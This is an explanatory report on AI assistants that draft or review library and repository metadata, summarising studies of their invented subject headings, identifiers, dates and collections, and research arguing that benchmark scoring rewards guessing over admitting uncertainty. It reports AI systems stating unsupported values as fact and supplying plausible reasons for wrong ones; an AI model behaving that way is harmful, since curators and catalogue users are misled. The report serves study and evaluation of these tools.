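# Hallucinated and misleading advice from AI assistants in metadata and documentation work

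## What are metadata and documentation tasks, and what do AI assistants do in them?

Metadata is structured information that describes a dataset, document or object, such as its title, creator, date and subject. Libraries, archives and data repositories keep it because people can't search a large collection by opening every item. A record is the set of metadata fields that describes one item, and it represents that item in searches, as Strecker (2026) explains in *Metadata conflicts and their impact on DataCite metadata completeness*. Documentation is less structured material that accompanies a dataset, such as a codebook that explains its columns. A curator prepares or checks records and datasets; in a library, this person is called a cataloguer.

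Since about 2024, a growing number of these institutions have tried out AI assistants, which are tools that use a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) to draft, suggest or check metadata and documentation.

### An example record

In an invented example, a sociologist named Ruth Halvorsen mails a questionnaire to 1,200 households in Duluth, Minnesota, in spring 2021. She asks how they heated their homes from 2015 to 2019, what it cost, and whether they ever went without heat. She then deposits the answers in a data repository, with a codebook and a two-page methods note. The repository's record has eight fields, each for one kind of information.

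| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Home Heating Survey, Duluth, Minnesota, 2015-2019 | The methods note |
| Investigator | Ruth Halvorsen, with her researcher identifier | The name from the methods note, the identifier from an outside register |
| Time period | 2015-2019 | The methods note |
| Geographic coverage | Duluth, Minnesota, United States | The methods note |
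| Summary | A paragraph on the survey's purpose and contents | Judgement |
| Subject terms | Home heating; energy costs | Judgement, within a fixed list |
| Licence | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 | Outside the item: the depositor's decision |
| Parent collection | Housing and Energy Archive | Outside the item: the repository's policy |

An assistant can copy the title, dates and place from the methods note, though it may copy the wrong date. The summary and subject terms take judgement. For example, two good curators might disagree about whether a survey about heating bills also belongs under "poverty". Nobody can work out the licence or the parent collection from the files alone, so an assistant that fills them in without being told is guessing. *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress* (2025) reports accuracy of up to 99% for title and author, which can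 be copied, and below 50% for subject and genre, which take judgement.

The subject field in this record takes its values from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of approved terms. Without such a list, some curators would write "home heating" and others "domestic heating", and a search for either term would miss the datasets labelled with the other. An ontology is a controlled vocabulary whose terms also have definitions, identifiers and stated relations to one another. In the Human Phenotype Ontology, which clinicians and biologists use to describe signs of disease, the term "ataxia" has a definition, a place under broader terms and the code HP:0001251.

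That code is an identifier, which stands for exactly one term or item. Halvorsen's would be an ORCID, a sixteen-character code that distinguishes her from any other researcher with the same name. Identifiers are convenient for computers but hard for people to check by eye. For example, the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), a large social science data archive at the University of Michigan, prints two different ORCIDs for the economist Robert Shiller, whom it uses as an example in two documents. One ORCID is in its guide for depositors, and the other is in the metadata schema of ICPSR (2026), the document that defines each field. Both codes have the right format and a correct check digit, so an automatic format check would pass either one.

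Real records are usually longer than the invented one. ICPSR's schema lists 41 elements, eight of them required, and some have rules that a newcomer would not guess. For example, an investigator's affiliation must be their employer at the time of the research, which may differ from the one on their current web page.

### Drafting and reviewing

Curators both draft and review such records. When drafting, they fill in some or all of the fields using the files and whatever else is known. When reviewing, they check an existing dataset or record for anything missing, inconsistent or false, either before release or years afterwards.

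An assistant can help draft metadata or review it, but its failures differ between the two tasks. When drafting, it can put a false value into the record. When reviewing, it can miss an existing error or flag a correct value as wrong. The distinction between the tasks is common in the field. The World Bank's *Generative AI for Metadata Quality*, for instance, separates assessing existing metadata from generating new metadata. A US federal grant described by IMLS, the Institute of Museum and Library Services, funds research at the University of Michigan and ICPSR on AI for both drafting and evaluating metadata.

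Libraries have tried AI more in drafting. Proffitt and Dortmund, writing for the research partnership of the library cooperative OCLC, report on a working group of seven metadata managers in Australia, Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. The managers could imagine using AI to find outdated terms, duplicates and anomalies in old records, but had not yet tried it.

### Why institutions want assistants

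The most obvious reason to use an assistant is to save time. In a timeline for depositors, ICPSR (2025) allows 2 to 16 weeks for curation, which includes processing the data, quality control and writing the record. Before that, consulting the depositor about missing files and disclosure risks may take up to 12 weeks. In *Enhancing Research Data Usability through TurboCurator*, Jackson, Doshi and colleagues (2025) also say that repeated exchanges between curator and depositor cause delays. An assistant that improves the description before a curator sees it might prevent some of those exchanges.

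Libraries have backlogs of gifts, self-published books and legal deposits that users cannot find because they have no catalogue record. A rough machine-made record would at least make them findable. Proffitt and Dortmund add the problem of books in scripts that no one on the staff can read. An assistant is most appealing for these books, but its records are also the hardest to check because the staff lack the language skills to do so. In *AI Metadata Enrichment for Libraries*, the vendor Ex Libris makes a similar case for assistants, citing the volume of new material and the many subjects in which cataloguers are not experts.

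The records that do exist often leave out information. Strecker examined the records that eight repositories in the geosciences and social sciences send to DataCite, an agency that registers permanent identifiers for datasets. DataCite's schema offers 85 elements, and on average the repositories used between 11% and 45% of them. Rohde, Iglesias and Vidal (2026), in *Mapping the Metadata Landscape of Energy Data Repositories*, harvested records from ten catalogues and found dataset titles nearly everywhere, though one platform had lost most of its titles in a change of schema. Only five of the ten captured licences, and only four had any information on the period the data covered.

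Sparse records are a weaker argument for AI assistants than they first appear. Some elements do not apply to every dataset, and missing information may already exist elsewhere. The emptiest records in Strecker's sample came from a Finnish archive that used nine elements in each record, although its local catalogue already held a description, subjects and place names for every dataset. The archive could fill those gaps without a language model by using a better crosswalk, a table that matches the fields of one schema to those of another. ICPSR staff make a similar point about their own work in a talk summarised by ICPSR (2026). In one rescued dataset, 58% of the files were duplicates, which staff found using checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents.

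### What the tools do

ICPSR's TurboCurator drafts titles, descriptions and keywords. Suppose Halvorsen uses it. She supplies her existing entries and pastes in further text, perhaps the methods note or a press release. The tool sends the text to an OpenAI model with instructions based on ICPSR's rules for good metadata, then shows her each suggestion with the rule behind it. She can accept, modify or ignore the suggestions. ICPSR restricts the tool to non-sensitive data. Users of Dataverse, a widely used repository program developed at Harvard, have to copy the results into their deposit by hand.

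Turbo Curator takes extra steps for keywords, which Kelly Doonan-Reed, the product owner at ICPSR, described in reply to Kirmis (2024), *Questions about Turbo Curator*, a discussion on the Dataverse community's forum. Before calling the model, the program searches ICPSR's thesaurus, its controlled vocabulary of social science terms, for candidate keywords and adds them to the prompt. Afterwards it checks whether the returned keywords are valid. This check guards against invented terms, but not against genuine thesaurus terms that don't suit the dataset. The developers also had to keep the model from returning nothing or making suggestions that made no sense. Jackson and colleagues still list generic or missing output among the tool's limitations, along with the risk that depositors rely on it too much.

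Bucketizer, also from ICPSR, has the simpler task of sorting deposited files into data, documentation and other material. It would classify Halvorsen's spreadsheet as data and her codebook as documentation. ICPSR staff present both tools as experiments and warn that "operationalizing is hard" because a working demonstration still needs infrastructure, security, governance and trained people.

*Improving Metadata Workflow in a Data Repository With AI-Generated Metadata Recommendations* (Treacy, 2026) describes a method for recommending subject categories for Dataverse datasets whose creators left the category blank. A language model turns each dataset's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program then finds existing datasets with descriptions close to the new one and recommends their subjects. Because the method reuses existing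 categories and doesn't generate text, it doesn't make up categories, but it can pass on one that somebody assigned wrongly to a similar dataset.

NASA's AI-Cure covers more of the process. Researchers submit space biology data to the agency's Open Science Data Repository with varied column names and terms. According to Alvarado, Nelson and colleagues, in *AI Curation Methods for NASA Scientific Data*, the software first matches terms to standard ontologies by spelling, counting how many single-character edits separate two words. This handles a large part of the work, and a language model is used only for the rest, where researchers used different words for the same concept. The model also suggests tags for each study, and a validation program makes it return them in a prescribed structure, though a correctly structured tag may still be false.

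Manepalli, Alvarado and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML Approaches to Automate Scientific Data Curation*, add that users can upload files to AI-Cure for summaries and keywords, and ask questions to a chatbot that retrieves studies from the repository. They expect a large reduction in manual work. Alvarado (2025), in the seminar abstract *An AI-Powered Platform for Standardizing Scientific Data*, says that the NASA platform has already launched and that a curator works with the models to fill the repository's pages.

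In libraries, a prominent product is the AI Metadata Assistant in Alma, a library management system sold by Ex Libris. The cataloguer types in a book's title and can attach up to four files, such as photographs of the back cover and table of contents. The assistant returns a draft in MARC 21, a standard format for catalogue records, and shows its suggestions in purple until the cataloguer saves them. According to Ex Libris' *The AI Metadata Assistant in the Metadata Editor*, the software checks suggested subjects against Library of Congress vocabularies. The assistant does not search online, but it does draw on what the model learned in training, so a publication year in the draft may come from the photographed title page or from that training.

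Ex Libris acknowledges that the assistant sometimes returns irrelevant edition information, breaks cataloguing rules or omits fields, and that it can give different answers for the same book on different days. When it enriches an existing record, the default setting keeps what the library has already entered but adds values to any repeatable field, so a poor subject heading can end up next to a good one. As of the May 2026 release, the assistant ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, which shows that a tool in daily use may run on a model well behind the newest.

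Some libraries build their own AI tools. *AI Subject Generation* (Deng, Piascik and colleagues, 2025) compares the Alma assistant with a script from the University of Central Florida. The script uses an OpenAI model to suggest subject terms, then checks them against FAST, a simplified subject vocabulary.

### Names for the errors

This advice can be bad in several ways, and a check that catches one kind of error may miss another.

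A hallucination is output stated as fact that the source does not support or that refers to something that does not exist. An assistant that cannot find Halvorsen's ORCID would be hallucinating if it supplied a plausible sixteen-character code that belongs to nobody. Looking up the code in the ORCID register would reveal the error.

A valid but wrong value is one that exists in the vocabulary and passes format checks but does not fit the item. Suppose the assistant enters 2021 as the time period of the heating survey. That year appears in the methods note, but it is when the questionnaire went out, and the data describe 2015 to 2019. ICPSR's deposit guide has separate fields for the collection date and the period the data describe, and it explains the difference at some length, presumably because depositors confuse them too. With 2021 in the time period field, a researcher who filters for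 data on 2017 will not find the survey.

Misleading recommendation is the broad term for any advice that would make a record worse if followed, whether invented, wrong, vague or a false alarm. Both errors above count once the assistant suggests them. In a third example, the assistant is asked to review the finished record, objects that the geographic coverage is incomplete, and proposes adding "Minnesota" and "United States". The survey did take place in both, but if the repository follows the same rule as ICPSR, which asks for only the narrowest place, the original entry was correct and the advice would make the record worse.

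Tests of assistants often measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of an assistant's answers or flags that are right. If it suggests ten subject terms for a dataset and six of them fit, its precision is 60%. Recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. If eight terms fit the dataset, including those six, its recall is 75%.

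## What kinds of mistakes do assistants make when they draft records, and how often?

Most tests of drafting cover only subject terms or class numbers. Wise, Fenlon and colleagues (2026), in *‘Appears to be about’*, checked whole records. Their sample was 140 scanned documents, photographs and other artifacts from a collection that volunteers had gathered on the history of 4-H, the largest youth development organisation in the United States. The researchers uploaded the files to the free version of ChatGPT and asked for records in Dublin Core, a simple metadata standard with 15 core elements such as title, creator and date. They kept their prompts informal to see what a small archive without AI expertise would get. The model was GPT-4o, which came out in 2024 and has since been superseded by newer models.

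Five coders compared the records with their sources, and a second coder reviewed 40 of the records. On average, 69.55% of a record's elements were accurate, so a full record of 15 elements had four or five wrong.

ChatGPT was more reliable when it marked a value as unknown. On average, the coders judged 81% of a record's unknowns to be correct, and in the median record all of them were. Leaving a field blank or marking it unknown when the evidence does not settle it is called abstention, and ChatGPT did it too rarely. The average record had 1.49 unknowns and about four wrong values. The 65 records with no unknowns were exactly as accurate as the other 75, at 69.6%. A curator could therefore mostly trust an "unknown" from this model, but could not assume that the source had supplied every value when a record had no unknowns.

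The errors in these records, and in tests by libraries, fall into seven kinds: invented terms and identifiers, unsupported details, valid but wrong values, values in the wrong field, vagueness, omission, and schema violations. A single value can be wrong in more than one way.

### Invented terms, identifiers and details

Many of the documented inventions are subject headings. The Library of Congress Subject Headings, a vocabulary that libraries use throughout the United States and elsewhere, lets cataloguers combine parts into long headings, such as "Art, Renaissance--Italy--Florence". The rules about which parts may follow which fill a 1,600-page manual, as Miller (2026) explains in *Validating Library of Congress Subject Headings*. An assistant can therefore combine real parts into an invalid heading that looks proper. For example, each part of "Sweden--Economic conditions--History" is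 real, but the manual never allows "History" after "Economic conditions".

Other invented headings are cruder. Dobreski and Hastings (2025), in *AI Chatbots and Subject Cataloging*, gave three chatbots book titles from a textbook and asked for subject headings. One answer, "Deserts--China--Periodicals--In Chinese", ends in a subdivision that does not exist. Another used the book's title, "The greatest weddings of all time", as the first part of the heading.

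ChatGPT also invented terms in the 4-H records by continuing a pattern. It correctly described the format of one file as "application/pdf", which comes from a standard list of media types. In later records from the same session, it entered "text/text document" and "image/scanned document", which also have a slash but are not on the list.

Class numbers, which give a book's topic and its place on the shelf, are identifiers too. When Dobreski and Hastings asked Google's Gemini for 25 numbers from the Library of Congress Classification, eight of the numbers it gave did not exist. Han (2026) found in *Are AI Models Getting Better at Cataloging?* that chatbots were also unreliable with URIs, the web addresses that identify authors in library name registers.

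An unsupported detail is a claim about the item that the source does not support. Wise and colleagues uploaded the 4-H items one at a time and told ChatGPT nothing about the collection they came from. ChatGPT often filled Dublin Core's element for related resources with collections that did not exist. For example, it listed one item as part of the "National 4-H Conference records and publications". The name is believable, and only somebody who knows the archive would know that the collection does not exist.

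In the most troubling case, ChatGPT transcribed a document and then drafted the record from its own transcription, which contained made-up headings, passages and contact information. The record fully agreed with the transcription, so a curator would have had to open the original scan to discover the problem.

Some details that go beyond the source are correct and useful. ChatGPT correctly identified a "Mr. Pressler" on a scanned page of the *Congressional Record* as Senator Larry Pressler. It also spelled out acronyms that a reader might not know. A rule against adding anything from outside the item would have prevented these additions as well as the imaginary collections. It would help if the model marked its inferences, as it did in one subject field that read "United States (assumed based on IRS reference)". More often it did not mark its guesses and inventions.

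### Real values that do not fit

Dates were a common source of valid but wrong values in the 4-H records. Many file names contained the item's scan date, and ChatGPT sometimes entered this as the item's date, even when the item plainly showed when it was made. A 1950s photograph dated this way would appear among material from the 2020s.

ChatGPT made a similar error with "Tape.pdf", a scan of a video cassette whose cover named the company that produced it, The Production Center at Arthur Young. ChatGPT described the item as a brochure and listed its creator as a person called Arthur Young. A program that checked whether each value appears in the source would have accepted that name, because the words "Arthur Young" are on the cover.

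Chatbots sometimes give reasons for a wrong value, which can make it harder to reject. Dobreski and Hastings asked Microsoft's Copilot for the Dewey Decimal number for a book on bush walking. Copilot gave the number for hazardous materials and explained that the terrain and the possible presence of camping fuels made the activity dangerous. In the same test, it gave HE355, the Library of Congress classification number for traffic engineering, to three books, one on railroads, one on masonry and one on investment planning.

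Assistants can also put a correct value in the wrong field. In several 4-H records, ChatGPT listed people as contributors to a document that only mentioned them. Holstrom, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Cataloging*, asked ChatGPT for the Dewey number of a book about editing. ChatGPT gave a suitable number, 808.027, but put it in MARC field 050, which is for Library of Congress numbers. In one 4-H record, the subject field contained "Extracted text from the first page of the PDF", which describes a step in ChatGPT's processing rather than the document's subject.

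Vague values are true but don't help much. An assistant listed "4-H Subcommittee" as the creator of one set of 4-H minutes, although the document named a more specific creator. Vague subject headings also make searches less useful. One chatbot in Dobreski and Hastings's test suggested "Biogeochemistry" for a book about the iron content of seawater. For a book on the naming of butterflies, ChatGPT suggested "Butterflies", where the textbook had "Butterflies--Nomenclature". For the same book, Gemini was too specific and added "History", which nothing in the title supported.

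### Missing values and broken rules

Of the 140 4-H records, 64 had fewer than 15 elements. This is not necessarily an error, because some elements do not apply to every item, but ChatGPT also left out values that were easy to find. It described a 56-page document in only two sentences. For another long document, it wrote what seems to have been a correct summary but left other fields blank that the same information would have filled.

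In at least one record, the assistant wrote placeholders, such as "[Insert estimated date, if available, e.g., 1950s or 1960s]". A placeholder is better than an invented date if a curator will finish the record, but otherwise the placeholder will appear in the public catalogue.

Nearly every record broke the schema. Dublin Core lets a curator repeat an element, so a document with three subjects gets three subject fields. In all but one record, ChatGPT put several values into one field. A person can read such a list easily, but software that treats the whole field as one term will not match it to other records on the same subjects. A few records contained elements from outside the standard, such as "location". Others mixed up two objects. One record described a conference booklet in some fields and ChatGPT's transcription of the booklet in others.

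*Integration of generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) in metadata training* (Zavalina, 2026) describes a course at the University of North Texas in which students asked various chatbots for Dublin Core records of research papers in spring 2025. Some of the records had an "Advisor" field, which Dublin Core does not have.

In *Are we there yet?*, Zavalin and Zavalina (2025) found that providing a link to the rules did not prevent such breaches. They asked ChatGPT 4, Gemini and the paid Gemini Advanced to describe one university department's website in four metadata standards, and linked to the standard's documentation in each prompt. When they requested the extended version of Dublin Core, which has more than 40 elements, all three tools returned the simpler 15-element version. For BIBFRAME, a newer and much more complex library standard, Gemini returned only links to web pages about the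 standard. ChatGPT's records were the most complete, but all three tools had similarly low accuracy. Because the study tested only one website, it is better evidence of what mistakes these tools can make than of how often they make them.

### How often headings and class numbers are wrong

In May 2024, Dobreski and Hastings tested three free chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Copilot, which newer models have since superseded. They used 98 exercises from a beginners' textbook. A student could answer most of them from a descriptive title. Fifty required a subject heading, 23 a Dewey number and 25 a Library of Congress class number.

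The researchers counted an answer as right if it matched the textbook or came close enough. Separately, they counted it as valid if it existed in the vocabulary and meant what the chatbot said it meant, even if it didn't suit the book.

| Task | Measure | ChatGPT 3.5 | Copilot | Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject headings | Right | 54% | 10% | 26% |
| Subject headings | Valid | 76% | 36% | 48% |
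| Dewey numbers | Right | 26% | 9% | 17% |
| Dewey numbers | Valid | 70% | 61% | 70% |
| Library of Congress class numbers | Right | 20% | 24% | 4% |
| Library of Congress class numbers | Valid | 52% | 52% | 13% |

The difference between "valid" and "right" is largest for Dewey. Across the three chatbots, 46 of the 69 Dewey answers were valid, but only 12 were right. A program that checked whether each number exists would have rejected only four. Of the 57 wrong answers, 27 were too broad, such as 720 for a book on cathedrals that belongs at 726.6, and 19 were for the wrong topic.

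Invention was a much bigger problem with subject headings, where 50 of the 101 wrong answers were headings that do not exist. Part of the reason is that nearly any short number means something in Dewey, as Dobreski and Hastings point out, so a number picked at random is likely to be real. A heading put together from plausible words often isn't. ChatGPT's most frequent error with headings was leaving out a necessary subdivision, while most of Copilot's and Gemini's wrong headings did not exist.

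Holstrom tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Copilot about a year later, around May 2025. The 40 works in this test were ten well-known books, ten more obscure ones, ten magazine articles available in full online, and ten books that Holstrom had made up. Holstrom gave both chatbots four requests for each work, covering two subject vocabularies and two classifications.

Of the 360 Library of Congress headings that Copilot suggested, 40.8% were not authorised, compared with 25.9% of ChatGPT's 340. Holstrom judged far fewer headings inaccurate, only 6% of Copilot's and 4% of ChatGPT's for the 30 real works. The chatbots usually found the right topic but often expressed it in words that the vocabulary doesn't contain. For Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, for example, Copilot suggested "Racism in technology", a plausible heading that is not authorised.

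Copilot's share of unauthorised headings rose from 29% for the well-known books to 49% for the invented ones. Holstrom concludes that Copilot was largely copying headings from existing catalogue records, which don't exist for invented books. Copilot's headings for a famous book, *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks*, support this, since six of the ten matched the Library of Congress record exactly, including some long and intricate ones. Holstrom says that ChatGPT also did worse on the invented books, but its share of unauthorised headings stayed between 25% and 27% for all four groups.

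Even for real books, no set of headings from either chatbot fully matched the Library of Congress record. Some of the extra suggestions were still worthwhile. For example, the Library of Congress gives a history of cycling in Seattle only two headings, on cycling and urban transportation, while the chatbots also proposed public health and climate change. Their wording for these topics was not authorised, but a cataloguer could look for the proper terms.

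In the student exercise, 12 submissions reported errors, and students found between one and 11 inaccuracies per record in these. Zavalina notes that most students overlooked others, so the true numbers were higher. One student's ChatGPT record described the wrong paper.

### Newer models

Han's study, published in August 2026, is one of the few to test the same chatbots twice. Han gave ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini scanned pages from seven publications, including a children's book, a book in Punjabi and a serial, and used four prompts to ask for catalogue records. Eight months later, after updates to all four models, Han repeated the test with the same items and prompts.

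The second round was clearly better, especially in copying text from the title page. The models generally wrote "Not Available" where the page did not supply a value, whereas in the first round they had made values up. Sometimes they gave reasons, such as that a name appeared in capitals on the cover. This is an improvement on the behaviour Wise and colleagues saw in GPT-4o, but Han gives neither error rates nor model versions, and seven publications is a small sample.

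Subject terms and URIs remained weak in the second round, and all the models still made errors with MARC fields. *Generative AI Meets Cataloging Practice* (2026), which tested several models with four kinds of prompt, lists the same weaknesses and found that detailed instructions and a sample record improved the results. But in Han's second round, the detailed prompt no longer had an advantage, and in some cases the simple one did better.

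Some of the newer models in Han's test also searched the web. Although they had seen only scanned pages, they found the kind of physical description that a printed book's catalogue record would include. This fills a gap but adds a new source of error, because a page count from the web may belong to a different edition.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

Dobreski and Hastings found that chatbots were worst at class numbers, getting between 4% and 26% right, whereas in Holstrom's test class numbers were their best result and matched the Library of Congress in 90% of the cases where a comparison was possible. Newer models may account for some of the difference, but the tests also used different books. Holstrom's comparison was limited to published books that the Library of Congress had already catalogued. When Copilot gave the correct number for *Algorithms of Oppression*, it linked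 to a PDF of the book's opening pages, where the number is printed. The 90% is a fair estimate for books whose numbers are already online, but a newly deposited dataset or an unpublished letter would have no existing number to look up.

Studies also differ in how generously they score. In Dobreski and Hastings's test, ChatGPT 3.5 gave an average of six headings per question. When the researchers graded only the best heading for each question, 76% of its answers were valid, but only 63% of all 298 headings were. Dobreski and Hastings also marked headings as wrong for being too broad, while Wise and colleagues accepted vague values as accurate. If the coders of the 4-H records had been as strict about vagueness, their 70% figure would have been lower.

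Results also depend on whether a study counts single values or whole records. Chow, Kao and Li (2024) asked ChatGPT for subject headings for 30 theses and dissertations, using only titles and summaries. According to Holstrom's account, it produced valid headings for 23.3% of the records. That figure could reflect the same quality of work as the 63% from Dobreski and Hastings. If each heading independently had a 63% chance of being valid, and a record passed only if all three of its headings were valid, about 25% of records would pass (0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.25).

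The best model can depend on whether it is judged by precision or recall. *A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis* (2025) compared models on Library of Congress headings. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall, finding 69% of the headings that human cataloguers had assigned. GPT-3.5, an older model, had the highest precision, largely because it suggested fewer terms. A small model, Llama-3.1-8b, suggested nearly 15 terms per book and found 43% of the right headings, but only 8% of its suggestions were correct. A cataloguer looking for ideas might accept a long list, but one who has to check every term would probably prefer a short one.

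These scores also depend on how closely a term has to match. For the book *Museum Rhetoric*, one of the cataloguers' headings was "nationalism". Llama suggested "National identity", which earned no credit, though a reader might find the two about equally useful. The paper reports a recall of 0.2 for this book, or one heading out of five, but two of the five, "Museums" and "Rhetoric", appear word for word in Llama's answer.

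The reference labels that researchers use as the standard for correct answers can themselves be wrong. They are called silver labels when there is reason to doubt them. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment in ETD Subject Classification* (Ingram, 2025) compared language models' labels with human ones for more than 9,000 theses and dissertations. The labels that thesis authors had chosen for their own work were often inconsistent, too broad or out of line with the research. When a model disagrees with a label like that, the model may be right.

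Even official headings contain some errors. Miller built a program that checks headings against the Library of Congress's rules and uses Claude Haiku 5.5, a current model, for the questions that need judgement. He ran 1,000 authorised headings through it with their authorised status hidden. The program rejected five, and Miller agreed with four of the rejections. One was "Military supplies--Japan", which the Library of Congress had approved even though its rules do not allow a place after "Military supplies". An assistant that suggested this heading would pass a test based on the official list but fail one based on the rules.

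## Why do assistants invent terms, identifiers and details?

A language model writes by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. If the code HP:0001251 often appeared beside "ataxia" in the training data, the model will probably produce it when someone asks for the code for ataxia. If a term and its code rarely appeared together, the model usually still produces a code in the right format, because the format is much easier to learn than the number.

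At least four things contribute to invented values: models learn rare facts poorly, their training and scoring reward guessing, forms require an answer, and earlier output in a session becomes part of the model's later input. The evidence is strongest for the first cause and weakest for the last.

### Models learn rare facts poorly

In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked two models to give, from memory, the codes of 18,988 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology and 4,023 terms in the section of the Gene Ontology that names parts of cells. GPT-4o gave the right code for 8.8% of the phenotype terms and 17.8% of the cell terms. Llama 3.1 405B gave the right code for 9.3% and 16.7%.

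The models' success at giving the right code for a term depended mostly on how much people use the term. Biologists annotate diseases with phenotype terms and proteins with cell terms, but they have never used 40.4% of the phenotype terms or 54.4% of the cell terms for this. The models gave the right code for only 0.3% of the unused phenotype terms and 0.4% of the unused cell terms. This implies that they were right for roughly 15% of the phenotype terms in use and 37% of the cell terms in use.

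Hier and colleagues compared nine possible predictors of whether a model would give the right code for a term. The best were the number of annotations that use the term and the number of times its code appears in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. The term's length and its depth in the hierarchy mattered little. The name of a phenotype term appears in the archive about 30,900 times on average, but its code appears only 1.1 times. For cell terms, the averages are about 4,000 and 9.9, and the models were nearly twice as accurate on them. A model therefore has plenty of text from which to learn what ataxia is but very little from which to learn its code, so a good definition from an assistant doesn't show that the code beside it is right.

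Unexpectedly, the models did better on phenotype codes that begin with three zeros, such as the code for ataxia. Hier and colleagues suggest that models split these codes into more predictable pieces. Another possibility is that the low numbers belong to older terms, which have had more time to appear in print.

These are correlations, but strong ones. Given one phenotype term that a model got right and one that it got wrong, a formula based on the nine predictors ranks the first higher about 95% of the time. The formula's overall accuracy of 93% to 95% is less impressive, because predicting failure for every term would be right about 91% of the time.

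An earlier test checked whether the wrong codes that models give exist. Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, asked four models for codes from four vocabularies: ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases; the whole Gene Ontology; Uberon, an ontology of anatomy; and Wikidata, a general knowledge base. GPT-4 did best on all four.

| Vocabulary | GPT-4's answers that were right | GPT-4's wrong answers that were invented codes |
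|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 37.5% | 30.2% |
| Gene Ontology | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| Uberon | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Wikidata | 0.7% | 15.1% |

Most of the wrong codes were real codes for something else. In Dewey, nearly any number is valid, but the Gene Ontology had only 42,854 concepts for ten million possible seven-digit codes. Fewer than one in 200 random codes would exist, yet 92% of GPT-4's wrong codes did. They often belonged to related terms, and on average the name for the wrong code shared about a third of its words with the right name. A program that only checks whether a code exists would pass nearly all of these errors. If it also displayed the official name beside the code, a curator could spot many of them.

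Bombieri and colleagues also sorted the Gene Ontology and ICD-10 terms into 50 groups by how many web pages contain both a term's name and its code. Accuracy rose almost consistently as this count increased. For GPT-4, the rank correlation was 0.98 in the Gene Ontology and 0.92 in ICD-10, where 1 would mean the two orderings match perfectly. GPT-4 made no mistakes in some of the most common Gene Ontology groups.

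Web counts are only a stand-in for training data, which most companies do not publish. The evidence is more direct for Pythia-12B, an older model whose documented training data includes part of its text from PubMed. Of Uberon's 15,543 codes, 15,494 appear nowhere in PubMed, and Pythia got no Uberon codes right.

The leading models of early 2026, which are newer than those discussed above, still often failed to answer questions about rare facts correctly. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four of them the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5 37%. The questions don't cover ontology codes, so the scores don't show how many codes a current model would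 recall.

### Training and scoring reward guessing

Rarity explains why a model lacks the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of "I don't know". The best-known explanation is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that the same team developed into the 2026 paper. Most of the team worked at OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, begins its explanation with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Spelling follows patterns, so spelling errors disappear as the model improves, but many facts follow no pattern. In the summary's example, a program can learn from labelled photos to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photos will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

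Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this, even for training text that contains no errors. They use the model as a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability greater than one divided by the number of possible false statements. They then imagine testing it on a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half false. The result is a lower limit on the model's errors when it writes:

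error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between the probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often they occur. Pretraining tends to keep this gap small.

For example, suppose the training data never mention a person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The classifier rejects every date because 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, so its error rate on the half-and-half mixture is 50%. The calibration gap is zero because the classifier accepts nothing. The formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also how often a random date would be wrong.

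A second result is that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because they appear often in the data, but a depositor's ORCID or the name of a small archive's collection is more likely to appear only once.

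Developers then train the model further to make it more useful and truthful, which removes many errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, models still guess because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than no answer. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

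Their 2026 experiment shows how this scoring can discourage a useful fix. Each of the four models answered every SimpleQA question twice and gave no final answer if its two answers were inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
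| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With the check, GPT-5's share of right answers fell by 7 points and its share of wrong answers fell by 30. A curator would probably welcome this, but GPT-5 would drop on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly says 2.) If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is above zero only when p is greater than 0.75.

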